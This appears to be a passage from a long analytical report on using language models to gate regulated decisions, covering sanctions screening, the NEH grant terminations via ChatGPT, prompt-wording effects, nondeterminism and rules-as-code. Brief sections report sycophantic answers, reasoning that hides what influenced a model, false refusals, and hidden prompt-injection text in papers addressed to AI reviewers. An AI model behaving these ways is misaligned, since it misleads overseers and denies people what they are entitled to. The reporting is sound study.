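Smith and colleagues' collection contains 755,540 pairs of records, and analysts judged about two-thirds of them. One pair describes two men named Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. They have different identity numbers, addresses and fathers, but a rule-based matcher gave the pair a match score of 0.98 out of 1.

That matcher wrongly matched 14.1% of the test pairs and missed true matches in 0.4%. GPT-4o reduced the wrong matches to 0.9% but missed slightly more true ones than the rules did. A small open model wrongly matched 3.0% of pairs and missed true matches in 0.5%, almost the same as the rules.

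Huyut's study, published in November 2026, tested personal names. Huyut created 12,200 fictional customers, including people from the UK and EU sanctions lists under altered names, and gave three open models a written policy. The policy let the models clear an alert only if the date of birth clearly conflicted with the list or the name was clearly a different one. A simple rule, used for comparison, cleared an alert only when the dates conflicted. The rule sent 298 innocent customers on for further review, while the models sent between 7 and 206. But the models also cleared between 1.6% and 2.2% of the listed people whose entries had raised an alert, while the rule cleared none.

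Those figures exclude 21 listed people to whom a coding error had given conflicting dates of birth. The error made the rule look worse than it was. All three models failed a safety test that Huyut had registered in advance, and had passed it only with these people included. But the rule's perfect record depends on accurate dates. The FCA found customer files with missing or placeholder dates of birth, and a placeholder could lead the rule to clear a listed person.

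Language models reduced both missed matches and false alarms in the Federal Reserve study, where the fuzzy methods had left room for improvement by missing many true matches. The rules in the two later tests were much more cautious and missed almost nobody, so the models could improve only on false alarms. A language model can therefore reduce both errors if the rule it replaces misses many true matches, but replacing a cautious rule saves work and may let a few more listed people through.

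Real alerts can be hard to classify. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 11,846 alerts from TikTok Pay, a payment service. Only 156 were true matches. GPT-4o alone caught 71% of the matches and cleared 65% of the rest. At those rates it would have missed 46 listed people and wrongly flagged about 4,000 customers. A match usually stops a customer from opening an account. When the company's experts answered 3,121 questions from the paper's system, it caught 94% of the matches and cleared 88% of the rest. These results are much worse than those in the Federal Reserve study, probably because the alerts contained few easy cases.

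The share of alerts that involve listed people also affects whether the reviews a model saves are worth the extra misses. In Huyut's test, the model that cleared the most innocent customers saved 291 reviews compared with the rule but missed 17 listed people, or about 17 reviews saved for each miss. Listed people were far more common in that test than at TikTok Pay, where they made up 1.3% of alerts. At that share, a model with the same error rates would save more than 800 reviews for each miss. A bank would still have to decide whether saving 800 reviews justifies one breach of sanctions.

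Better reading is a weak argument for using a language model when the difficulty does not lie in the wording. In detecting money laundering, for example, much of the evidence is in patterns of payments. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) reports that a language model working alone scored 0.41 on F1, a measure that is high only if a system finds most of the suspicious alerts and raises few false ones. Conventional machine learning did better. Giving the model retrieved evidence raised its score to 0.59, and a fuller system reached 0.62.

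### Compared with the people who decide now

A model that misses 2% of listed people might still improve on the present system. Human reviewers are slow and inconsistent, so supporters of these models argue that the fair comparison is with that system.

At TikTok Pay, an expert took about 12 minutes to review a case, while the system with expert help took less than half a minute. In Britain, more than a quarter of firms told the FCA they took three to five days on average to close an alert about a name. The FCA also lists poor handling of alerts as a common cause of suspected breaches. At one bank, analysts under pressure to meet targets skipped a mandatory step and missed a link between salary payments and a sanctioned shipowner.

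Software and a human reviewer can also fail on the same customer. In February 2023 a person under UK sanctions opened an account at a division of Bank of Scotland. The passport spelled the name slightly differently from the sanctions list, and the bank's software raised no sanctions alert. During a separate check on politically connected customers, a reviewer discovered that the customer had been under sanctions, but wrongly concluded that the UK had lifted them. Another £75,000 reached the account before the bank restricted it four days later. OFSI, the UK Treasury's sanctions office, fined the bank £160,000 (*Imposition of Monetary Penalty*, 2026).

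Researchers can measure disagreement by having a second person examine the same file. When the inspector general had experts re-examine Medicare Advantage denials, the experts disagreed with 13% of them. The sample contained no approvals, so it doesn't show how often the experts would have disagreed with those. Software may also have contributed to some of the denials.

Many tests of language models treat human decisions as the correct answers, so they cannot compare the models with human reviewers. He and colleagues list human experts as 100% accurate, which appears to be an assumption, not a finding. A fair comparison would give the same files to a model and to reviewers working at their normal speed, and have a separate panel determine the correct answers.

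### When the same error repeats

Critics can reply that human errors vary from one reviewer to the next, whereas a model may make the same error in every similar case. Suppose each reviewer wrongly refuses 10% of customers with a certain kind of name, and these errors are independent. A refused customer who applies again to a different reviewer has a 90% chance of success, so only 1% of customers with such names are refused twice. If a model always misreads that kind of name, it refuses all of those customers every time they apply. The model may still have the lower overall error rate if such names are rare. Repeated errors also help sanctioned people, who can reuse a spelling that passes at every bank with the same model.

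Huyut found errors that clustered in this way. DeepSeek's model missed 21 listed people, 20 of whom had a date of birth that differed slightly from the list, for example with the day and month swapped. Google's Gemma mostly failed by treating typing errors and reordered names as different names. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) reports a failure that would affect a whole language community. In questions asked in Marathi, a small Qwen model correctly recognised two names as the same person's in 35.1% of cases when the names were in Latin letters, but in only 8.5% when they were in Devanagari, the script used for Marathi.

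Fixed rules also repeat their errors, as Apple's did for about two years, so the risk of repeated errors is a reason to keep people involved rather than to prefer rules. Human errors are not fully independent either, since reviewers share training, targets and prejudices. A repeated error may also be easier to find in an audit, and one correction can fix it everywhere.

However, correcting a model is less predictable than correcting a rule. Under Huyut's written policy, a swapped day and month did not count as a conflict, but DeepSeek's model still treated such dates as conflicting.

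A second model can catch some of the first model's errors if the two fail in different ways. OpenSanctions uses this method to merge duplicate records in its database. One model proposes a decision, another looks for reasons to distrust it, and a person decides if they disagree. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* describes two Austrian records that the system correctly kept apart despite a similarity score of 0.97. They belonged to substitute council members in different villages, Schlins and Schruns. But OpenSanctions has also seen models struggle to recognise that a defence minister can later become prime minister. If both models make that mistake about the same record, they will agree, and the case won't reach a person.

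## Why a model's yes or no may not apply the legal test

In sanctions screening, the legal test is whether the customer is the person on the list, and the model answers that question directly. For many other regulated actions, someone first has to turn the legal test into a prompt, and the prompt may test for something different. If it does, even a model that reads every word correctly will not be applying the legal test.

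A lawful decision applies a stated test to the facts relevant to that test, and the decision-maker gives the reasons that led to the outcome. Critics of language-model gates argue that a model asked for a label can fail at each step. The prompt may set a looser test than the law does, the model may be given a two-sentence summary instead of the file an official would have, and its explanation may have played no part in producing the label.

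Suppose an agency may end a grant only if the recipient has broken its terms, and 10 of 1,000 recipients have done so. An official instead asks a model whether each project has anything to do with the climate. The model makes no errors and answers "yes" for 600 projects. If the official ends all 600 grants, at least 590 terminations, or 98%, will be unlawful. A test that compared the model's answers with people's answers to the same prompt would still show 100% accuracy.

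### How ChatGPT came to screen humanities grants

Something similar happened in 2025 at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the US agency that funds historical research, museums, archives and similar work. Outside experts review grant applications first, and by law the chairperson can approve most grants only after an advisory council has made a recommendation. Federal rules let an agency end a grant if the recipient breaks the grant's terms, but NEH had almost never done so. A senior official who had worked there for about two decades could recall only "a couple" of terminations.

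In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated the grants awarded since January 2021 as having a high, medium, low or no connection to DEI and related topics. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two members of the president's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), took over the review. Judge Colleen McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, found that neither man had previous experience in government or in awarding grants.

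Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "equality". He then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to end among those that staff had marked as unrelated to DEI. He pasted in each short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and add an explanation, all in fewer than 120 characters. Fox gave it no definition of DEI and admitted he was unsure how it interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications.

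ChatGPT connected a whaling museum's new pavilion with DEI because the museum had promised an "inclusive" experience. It also answered "Yes" for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, which would celebrate the period's architecture and culture, and for an edition of ancient Roman laws, which would help people understand Roman history. It flagged a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes as well. Because the prompt asked about any connection "at all", such answers are hard to call wrong, but they are irrelevant to whether a recipient kept to the terms of a grant.

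Fox copied the explanations into the spreadsheets he sent to NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, who did not know that ChatGPT had written them. McDonald replied that there was no reason to cancel a grant if its explanation showed no DEI component, but that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, and DOGE sent the termination letters under McDonald's name in early April.

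### How many grants a "Yes" ended

The opinion does not give the share of grant descriptions that drew a "Yes" from ChatGPT. DOGE's lists of grants to cancel contained about 1,477 entries, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. According to McMahon, the officials ended 1,057 grants because they considered them related to DEI. That total combines ratings by NEH staff with ChatGPT's answers, so it is not the number that ChatGPT flagged. Roughly 72% of the cancelled grants (1,057 of 1,477) carried a DEI label from either source.

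Cavanaugh testified that no grant related to DEI could go on the list of those to keep, so a "Yes" from ChatGPT was enough to end a grant. About 400 grants without a DEI label were also on the cancellation lists, and fewer than one in ten unlabelled grants survived, so a "No" gave little protection. If ChatGPT had answered "No" for the whaling museum, DOGE would probably still have cancelled the grant because the previous administration had awarded it. ChatGPT therefore influenced the recorded reason for ending grants more than it influenced which grants ended.

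### What the court decided about the AI tool

The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), other scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grant recipients sued. On 7 May 2026 the court held the terminations unlawful on three grounds, none of which depends on the use of AI.

Congress had given DOGE no authority over NEH grants, and DOGE would still have lacked it if Fox and Cavanaugh had read every application in full. The terminations also violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because the officials penalised grants for their perceived viewpoint and their association with the Biden administration. The officials also violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to terminate. ChatGPT's explanations and Fox's list of search words were both important evidence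 of the equal protection violation.

The government argued in its defence that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. Judge McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, and the government could not name one case in which Fox had disagreed with a "Yes" and spared the grant. The judge held that when the government adopts a model's classifications in its official actions, those classifications count as the government's own under the Constitution.

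This part of the ruling could matter to any public agency that uses a language-model gate, but it comes from a trial court, whose decisions do not bind other courts. It concerns officials who adopted the labels wholesale, so it leaves open how a court would treat labels that an official had checked and sometimes overruled. It rests on constitutional duties, which generally apply to governments and not to private insurers or banks.

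The court did not decide whether the method was too careless to be lawful. The plaintiffs had also argued that ending grants in bulk, without considering each one, was "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main US law on how agencies make decisions. A ruling on that claim would have directly addressed the undefined term and the unread applications. McMahon did not rule on it because recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether such claims about grants belong in her court, and because the plaintiffs had already won the same relief on other grounds. She severely criticized the prompt but did not hold that asking a model such a question is unlawful in itself.

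The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and ACLS told grant recipients that the government must comply with the ruling in the meantime. The ruling requires the government to withdraw the termination notices but does not order immediate payment. ACLS had appealed in August 2025 against an earlier order that dismissed some of its claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* reports that in November 2026 the Court declined to hear a related dispute over research grants at the University of California. That refusal sets no precedent, so it does not settle the NEH appeal.

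### Answers that change with the question

The questions "Does this project relate at all to DEI?", "Is it mainly about DEI?" and "Does it promote DEI?" are three different tests. For the whaling museum, the answer might be yes to the first and no to the other two. A careful lawyer would choose the wording that matches the law.

A model can give different answers to two prompts that mean the same thing to a lawyer, which is harder to guard against. In *Not Ready for the Bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether models give stable answers about how legal language applies to a set of facts. They found that changing the format of the question could lead a model to a very different conclusion. The models' answers also agreed only weakly to moderately with people's judgements, and the agreement varied widely between models and versions of the question.

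Some models also lean towards one answer. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave people and models the same moral dilemmas, and reworded some so that "yes" meant what "no" had meant before. Most of the models answered "no" too often, but the people did not, so the models' advice could change with the wording. The models also chose inaction over action more often than people did. The researchers traced both tendencies to the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

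If a model leans toward answering "no", the wording of a gate's prompt can change how many people are refused. Suppose the model answers "no" to 60% of 1,000 borderline requests, however the question is worded. It refuses 600 people if the prompt asks whether to approve the request, and 400 if the prompt asks whether to refuse it. The choice of verb changes the outcome for at least 200 people, and whoever wrote the prompt may not have realized that it would.

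ChatGPT's answers in the NEH case don't show an obvious lean towards "no". The words "at all" made "Yes" easy to justify, and they may have outweighed any such lean. A lean measured on moral dilemmas may therefore be weaker, absent or reversed on another task. Newer models have also replaced those that Cheung and colleagues tested. An operator can check its own gate by asking about the same cases with opposite wordings of the question. If a model answers "no" both to "Does this patient meet the criteria?" and to "Does this patient fail to meet the criteria?", neither answer is a sound basis for a decision.

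### Labels that depend on who is asking

Two of the NEH grants were for projects with military veterans. One would have held discussions about Chinese American veterans' experiences in several wars, and ChatGPT labelled it DEI because the project recognised their contributions. The other would have brought veterans and other West Texas residents together to read literature about war. ChatGPT answered "No" and explained that the project "focuses on veterans". McMahon treated the different labels as a distinction based on race.

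The pair is good evidence of how DOGE selected grants, but weaker evidence of bias in the model. The descriptions differed in other ways, and a model asked about diversity is likely to mention ethnicity. In hundreds of cases, ChatGPT's explanations relied on a protected characteristic alone, and Fox agreed with that approach. He testified that a film about the Colfax Massacre, a mass killing of Black Americans in 1873, counted as DEI because it was "focused on a singular race". Fox's word search had already singled out grants about Indigenous and gay people without a language model. ChatGPT mostly applied a discriminatory criterion that the officials were already using.

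To find out whether a model adds bias of its own, researchers have to change only a person's group membership in a question where it should be irrelevant. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2024) did this with real mortgage applications. It varied the applicant's stated race and credit score and asked language models whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often than otherwise identical white applicants. A Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval.

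Adding one sentence that told the model to decide without bias largely removed the gap in approvals, so the fairness of the gate depended on whether someone had thought to write it. Fox testified that he had done nothing to stop ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI from discriminating by race. Lenders could also leave race out of the prompt, though names, addresses and an applicant's own account can still reveal it. The experiment used older models, so its figures don't measure the bias of current ones, but its method of changing only the group and counting how many decisions change still works.

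### Reasons written after the label

A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, and each word can depend only on what came before it. Fox's prompt required "Yes" or "No" first, so unless the model had worked through the question before replying, the explanation could not influence the label. ChatGPT had to write a short explanation to fit the answer it had already given, which may be why so many of the explanations are strained. One connected a medical humanities course with DEI because it would improve students' well-being.

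Judge McMahon suggests another explanation, that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted grounds for termination, and supplied them. This is possible, since models sometimes tell users what they seem to want to hear, but nobody tested it in this case. The order of the answer and the words "at all" are enough to explain most of the examples.

If a designer asks for the reasoning before the label, the reasoning can influence the label, but the model may still omit other things that influenced it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. If an applicant's surname influenced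 a gate in the same way, the written reasons might not mention it.

Officials also invent reasons after deciding. In the letters that ended the NEH grants, they did so without using ChatGPT. One version cited the agency's changed priorities and an order to cut bureaucracy but didn't mention DEI. The plaintiffs' lawyers discovered the real basis by obtaining the spreadsheets and questioning Fox under oath. Nobody can usefully cross-examine a model, but an auditor can test it in a way that is impossible with a person, by deleting the word "inclusive" from the whaling museum's description, asking again and seeing whether the answer changes.

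An explanation can help a reviewer even if it did not produce the label. McDonald read several of ChatGPT's explanations, saw that they did not support the label, and objected on that basis. He could judge whether the stated reason would justify ending the grant, but not whether it was the model's actual reason. Whether the stated reason justifies the decision is usually the more urgent question for an applicant, but an appeal is hard to win when the actual reason is hidden.

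### Applicants who write for the model

Once people know that a model reads their requests, they will choose wording to suit it. Much of this is harmless. Grant applicants have always tried to use the words that reviewers look for, and NEH's applicants had a particular reason to mention inclusion and underserved groups, because the agency's statute calls for "particular regard" to traditionally underrepresented scholars and institutions. In 2025, phrases that may have helped a project win its grant became grounds for terminating the grant. Future applicants therefore have good reason to remove such phrases, whether or not they change the project.

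A label that depends on phrasing becomes less informative as applicants learn which phrases work. It also favours people who can afford advice. A hospital that submits hundreds of requests to an insurer will soon learn which wording gets approved, while a patient who writes one appeal will not.

Some writers also address instructions to the model. In July 2025 Nikkei reported that 17 research papers contained hidden text telling AI reviewers to assess them favourably. A model can treat text it is supposed to evaluate as instructions to follow, a mistake a human reviewer would be unlikely to make. Developers have trained models to resist such instructions, with partial success. A gate is safest where the answer depends on records the applicant does not write, such as a pharmacy's dispensing history.

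### How much a better prompt would fix

Supporters of language-model gates can argue that the NEH prompt was badly designed, so the case provides little evidence about what a good prompt could do. A competent designer would write out the legal test, supply the full file, and let the model answer "insufficient information". The NEH prompt might have included the terms of the award, the recipient's financial and project reports, and the question "Has this recipient broken the terms of the award?"

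This reply is largely right about the absurd labels. If the prompt had asked the legal question, the Roman laws and the Albany house would have raised no concern. Even if Fox had still used only the short descriptions, a sound model would have answered "insufficient information" for almost every grant, because a summary of a planned project has no information about how the recipient later behaved.

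However, the person who writes the prompt also has to want the right answer. Fox testified that he was looking for additional grants to put "on the road to termination". A well-designed prompt would have defeated that purpose. A precise definition of DEI would not have made the terminations lawful either. McMahon held that the labels' accuracy did not matter, because the government could not penalise the viewpoint, and DOGE had no power to end the grants on any ground.

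A better prompt doesn't fix every fault, even when the operator acts in good faith and has the authority to decide. Where the law sets a standard such as "medically necessary", the wording of the question can still affect the answer. Giving the model the full file provides more relevant facts, but also more clues to the applicant's race or religion and more text that the applicant may have written to influence the model. The model may answer "yes" when it should have chosen "insufficient information", and the reasons it gives may omit what influenced its answer.

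An operator can measure most of these remaining faults before the gate goes live. It can take past cases that qualified people decided on the full file and count how often the label changes when it rewords the question without changing its meaning, swaps details that reveal the applicant's group, or removes persuasive language. If rewording alone changes 5% of labels, the outcome of 500 in every 10,000 requests depends on which version of the prompt the operator chose.

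## What deterministic checks guarantee and what they cannot

A coded rule that compares a prescription's date with today's date gives the same result however the patient words her request. This reliability is the main argument for using code instead of a language model for as much of a regulated decision as possible.

Supporters of deterministic checks argue that an authority should treat like cases alike. If two patients have the same medicine, dose and prescription date, a service that renews one prescription should renew the other. A deterministic check ensures this because it is a coded rule that always gives the same result for the same recorded facts. Staff can test the rule before using it, for example on invented prescriptions dated one day inside and one day outside the limit, and can later trace each decision to the line of code that produced it. A language model may answer the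 same request differently on two occasions, and nobody can trace its answer to a particular line of code. Supporters conclude that code should apply every legal condition it can express.

Outsiders can also use coded rules to check decisions. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) encodes California's eligibility rules for food assistance to test the reasons agencies gave applicants.

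Treating like cases alike also means treating different cases differently, but a program can tell cases apart only by the facts in their records. If two patients' records match and the program renews one prescription, it will renew the other too, even if one of the patients has begun to faint and the record doesn't show it.

### Why the same model can give different answers

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. Software then picks one, often with some randomness, which developers control through a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable option, so the same request should produce the same answer.

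A language model may give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero. In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one request 1,000 times to a large Qwen model at that setting and got 80 different answers, according to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026). Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the variation mainly to changes in how many requests a server handles at once.

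Because computers round numbers, a language model's answer about one patient can depend on how many other people are using the service. If a computer keeps only three digits of any number, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it first adds the two small numbers to get 0.8, the total rounds to 101. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which its chips add numbers. When two possible next words are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may differ.

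In the experiment, the answers first diverged at about the 103rd word or word fragment. A gate that returns only "yes" or "no" is therefore unlikely to be affected unless the two labels are nearly tied. The risk is higher if the model reasons at length before answering. Engineers can prevent the divergence by fixing the order of the calculations. When Thinking Machines Lab did so, all 1,000 answers matched. This slows the model down, but LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports reducing the slowdown from 61.5% to about 34%.

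Fixing the arithmetic does not help if the supplier changes the model. Simpson, Kozak and Doake found in *Confidently Wrong* (2026) that GPT-5.4's score on a test of insurance rules rose from 96.6% in March 2026 to 100% in April, with the same prompt and model name. Only two of 58 answers changed, which ordinary variation could explain. Their results for Claude Opus 4.6 are stronger evidence of a change. It failed 7 of 68 scenarios about an invented law on certifying spacecraft in March, but only one in April. Both scores improved, but an operator that had measured its gate's error rate in March would no longer have known it in April.

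### Repeatable answers can be wrong

The spacecraft law contained rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". Simpson and colleagues ran each of the seven failed scenarios ten more times in March. Claude wrongly rejected an eligible applicant in all 70 runs, so its answers were consistent but incorrect.

A longer prompt that told the model to consider each exemption separately reduced the false refusals from seven to four but introduced 20 false approvals. A programmer who found a missing exemption in a coded rule could add it without changing the other exemptions, and could rerun every old test to check.

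Simpson and colleagues have a commercial interest in this comparison, because their company, Aethis, makes a rule engine. The engine answered all 225 of their scenarios correctly, but the coded rules also defined the correct answers, so the result shows only that the code ran as written. Their test on 949 cases from LegalBench, an outside collection of legal tasks, is better evidence, and the engine was again more accurate than each of three leading models.

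### Where to put a rule

The five conditions for the blood pressure refill fit into a few lines of simplified code:

```
1  if the medicine is not on the permitted list:    refuse
2  if the patient lives outside the state:          refuse
3  if the prescription is over 12 months old:       refuse
4  if the current dose differs from the last one:   escalate
5  if new symptom = "yes" or "cannot tell":         escalate
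6  otherwise:                                       approve
```

Lines 1 to 3 need only the patient's account and pharmacy record, so a designer can run them first and reject an ineligible request before a model reads it. Utah's restricted drug list and the fuzzy matching in the sanctions cascade both run before the model in this way. But no later step can correct a mistaken rejection. If a patient has moved back to the state but her account still has the old address, line 2 rejects her request before the model reads her explanation.

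The designer can also put the rule after the model. The model reads the message and the record and recommends an outcome, and the program then blocks any approval that fails lines 1 to 3. This makes the rule a hard stop, which no model output can override. It prevents some false approvals but no false refusals. If the model refuses a patient who meets every condition, the refusal stands because the program can only block approvals.

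In the third arrangement, the model only extracts the facts for lines 4 and 5, which are the dose the patient now takes and whether she reports a new symptom. The program, instead of the model, then applies the rule to decide the outcome, so the model can no longer refuse her for a reason that the rule doesn't contain.

This protection depends on running the code, because asking a language model to apply the coded rule brings the uncertainty back. *Know Your Limits* (2026) compares language models with a solver, a program that derives conclusions mechanically, on legal texts translated into formal logic. The models' conclusions still differed from the solver's, and the solver more often reported that there was too little information to decide.

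### A minimum that the model cannot lower

In *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026) tested a rule placed after the model. The model helped set up accounts for new employees of a contact-centre company by choosing standard scrutiny, enhanced scrutiny or human approval for each employee. The company's policy required human approval for anyone with high-level data access who was also a manager, an executive or a contractor. The company invented 166 employee profiles to resemble its real ones, and 43 of them required human approval under this policy.

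The researchers' program calculates the minimum level that the policy requires and compares it with the model's choice. The outcome is whichever is stricter:

final level = max(model's choice, policy minimum).

If the model returns something unusable, such as a level that doesn't exist or an answer without a reason, a fallback rule sets the level from the policy.

| | Required human approvals triggered, out of 43 | Unnecessary human approvals, out of 123 |
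|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 without the minimum | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 with the minimum | 43 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 without the minimum | 43 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 with the minimum | 43 | 8 |

Without the minimum, Qwen2.5 put all 43 sensitive employees in the enhanced category. This category reflects a higher risk but is one level below the human approval that the policy required. Its overall accuracy was still 74%, because it correctly sent none of the other 123 employees for human approval. It was also inconsistent, giving only 73% of employees the same level in all three runs at a low temperature of 0.2. The minimum raised this to 100%.

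Llama 3.1 had the opposite fault and sent ten people for approval unnecessarily. The minimum could not correct this because it never lowers a level, so the small drop from ten to eight probably reflects variation between runs. The fallback rule made little difference to the approvals, supplying two of Llama's 43, while the model proposed the other 41.

The models had a serious handicap because the prompt did not contain the policy. It is unsurprising that they could not reproduce one company's rule from a general sense of risk. A larger model with the policy in its prompt might have made few of these mistakes. The perfect scores with the minimum were also inevitable, because the minimum and the correct answers came from the same policy. Pacella and colleagues acknowledge that a plain rule could have made this decision alone. Adding a model is worthwhile only if it can spot reasons for more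 scrutiny that the policy's writers did not foresee.

The guarantee comes from calculating the minimum from the employee's record, so a fixed rule that depends on the model's own output is weaker. Ali, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, classified patients' notes by type of bone or joint problem. Fixed rules accepted a classification only if the classifier was confident, the symptoms supported it and the language raised no concerns. On 5,000 notes, the rules accepted 72.3% of the classifications. Of those, 84.4% were right, compared with 71.5% when the system accepted everything, and accepted errors fell from about 1,425 to about 564. The rules gave the same result each time, but they could not stop an error that the classifier made confidently and the symptoms seemed to support.

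### Letting the model supply only the facts

In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested the arrangement in which a rule decides, using 100 invented US tax cases and nine sections of the tax code, which earlier researchers had edited to remove ambiguity. Models either calculated the tax directly or wrote a program for a separate engine to run. The programs were in Prolog, a language for stating facts and logical rules. In some tests the model coded both the law and the taxpayer's facts. In others, people had already coded the law correctly, and the model coded only the facts, with five similar cases as examples.

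The researchers also assigned a dollar cost to each outcome. If the system overstated the tax, the cost was the amount overpaid. If it understated the tax by more than $5,000 and more than 10% of the true amount, the cost was a penalty of 20% of the shortfall. Other understatements cost nothing. An abstention, where the system gave no answer, cost $270, the average amount an American spends to file a tax return.

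| What GPT-5 did | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated the tax directly | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| Coded the law and the facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| Coded only the facts | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| Coded only the facts, twice, and answered if the results agreed | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |

When GPT-5 wrote both the law and the facts as code, it got fewer cases right than when it calculated the answer directly, but the average cost fell by more than half. Many of the programs failed to run, but each failure costs $270, while a wrong answer can cost thousands of dollars.

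The number of errors was a poor guide to their cost. When GPT-5 coded only the facts, its nine errors cost $228 in total, or an average of $2.28 per case, and its five abstentions added $13.50 per case. GPT-4.1, an older model, made eight errors on the same task, but they cost more than $23,000. Requiring two matching results removed three of GPT-5's errors but did not reduce the $228 total, because those three had cost nothing under this pricing. It also led to five more abstentions, which added $1,350.

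These prices reflect the taxpayer's position. A small understatement costs her nothing, but the government still loses the revenue.

### A correct rule with a wrong fact

GPT-5's nine errors occurred even though the coded law was correct, so they must have come from the facts the model supplied. The same can happen with the refill. Suppose the patient writes, "I've been on one and a half tablets since I saw the doctor in May." The model records the tablet strength, 20 mg, as her current dose. Line 4 compares this with the 20 mg on her last prescription, finds no difference and lets the request through. But she is taking 30 mg, so a clinician should have seen the request.

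Testing the rule would not reveal this error, because the rule is correct. Checking the extracted dose against the pharmacy record would not help either, because the record also lists 20 mg. The service could ask the patient to confirm that she takes one 20 mg tablet a day. It could also require the model to quote the words that support each fact, so that a reviewer could see "one and a half tablets" beside the extracted dose.

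Small error rates add up when a rule needs several facts. If a model extracts each of five facts correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all five right in about 90% of cases. Designers can reduce the risk by taking facts from reliable existing records where possible and using the model only for the rest.

### When a model writes the rule

Someone also has to turn the law into code. Governments have begun to publish official versions of some laws as code, an approach called rules as code. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives examples from New Zealand, France and the Australian state of New South Wales, which coded a regulation on community gaming in 2020. Language models could make this work much cheaper, and a lawyer could check the code once, before it decided any cases.

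Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes a 2025 test in which researchers gave GPT-4o a template of the rules for US food assistance and asked it to fill in the values for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. From memory, the model got none of the income and asset limits right. When the researchers let it search the states' policy documents, it got every value right in most categories. One exception was how long Georgia approves benefits for, which was not in the documents. The model gave a wrong answer instead of leaving the field blank. GPT-4o is now old, and filling in a template that people have designed is much easier than coding a whole law.

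In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) gave newer models the harder task of writing programs to decide whether a South Korean company legally counted as a small or medium enterprise, a status that brings tax and procurement benefits. When the prompt contained exactly the right legal provisions, programs by Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed with Bae's own reading of the law in 98.9% of cases, but with the companies' own reports in only 89.0%. Bae's hand-written program agreed with those reports at almost the same rate. An agency that tested the code only against its own reading of the law would have overestimated how well the code matched practice.

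Some of the companies' reports may be mistaken, and Bae's program leaves out tests of ownership, an omission that seemed to explain about a third of a sample of the mismatches. Another source of error was a missing legal clause. When South Korea changed its size limits in 2015, a clause at the end of the amending decree let companies that already had the status keep it until March 2018. Adding this clause and a related limit to the hand-written program raised its agreement with the reports for 2015 to 2017 from 83–86% to 89–90%. A program based only on the decree's main text would have refused many companies that still qualified.

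The clause was also ambiguous about what happened after March 2018. Its two possible readings gave different answers in 189 cases, and the companies' reports supported Bae's reading in 130 of them. No court or ministry has settled which reading is correct, but a program has to adopt one or send the case to a person.

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, showed how to expose such choices before a program is deployed. They had nine language models turn ten provisions of EU law into logical rules, then used a solver to find cases in which the rules gave different results. The models split about evenly on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits police from using AI to categorise people by race from biometric data, a question on which legal commentators also disagree. A drafter could give such cases to a lawyer, who would choose the reading openly.

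People also encode the same law differently. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which three experienced coders independently encoded provisions of Australia's Copyright Act. None of their rules matched exactly, and only 3% matched in meaning.

### Robodebt and MiDAS: one wrong rule for everyone

Coded rules have caused serious harm without language models, as in Robodebt, a debt recovery scheme that Australia's welfare agency ran from 2015 to 2019. A person's benefits depended on her earnings in each fortnight. The agency took her annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as her earnings in every fortnight. If this average was more than she had reported, the agency claimed a debt unless she could disprove it, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

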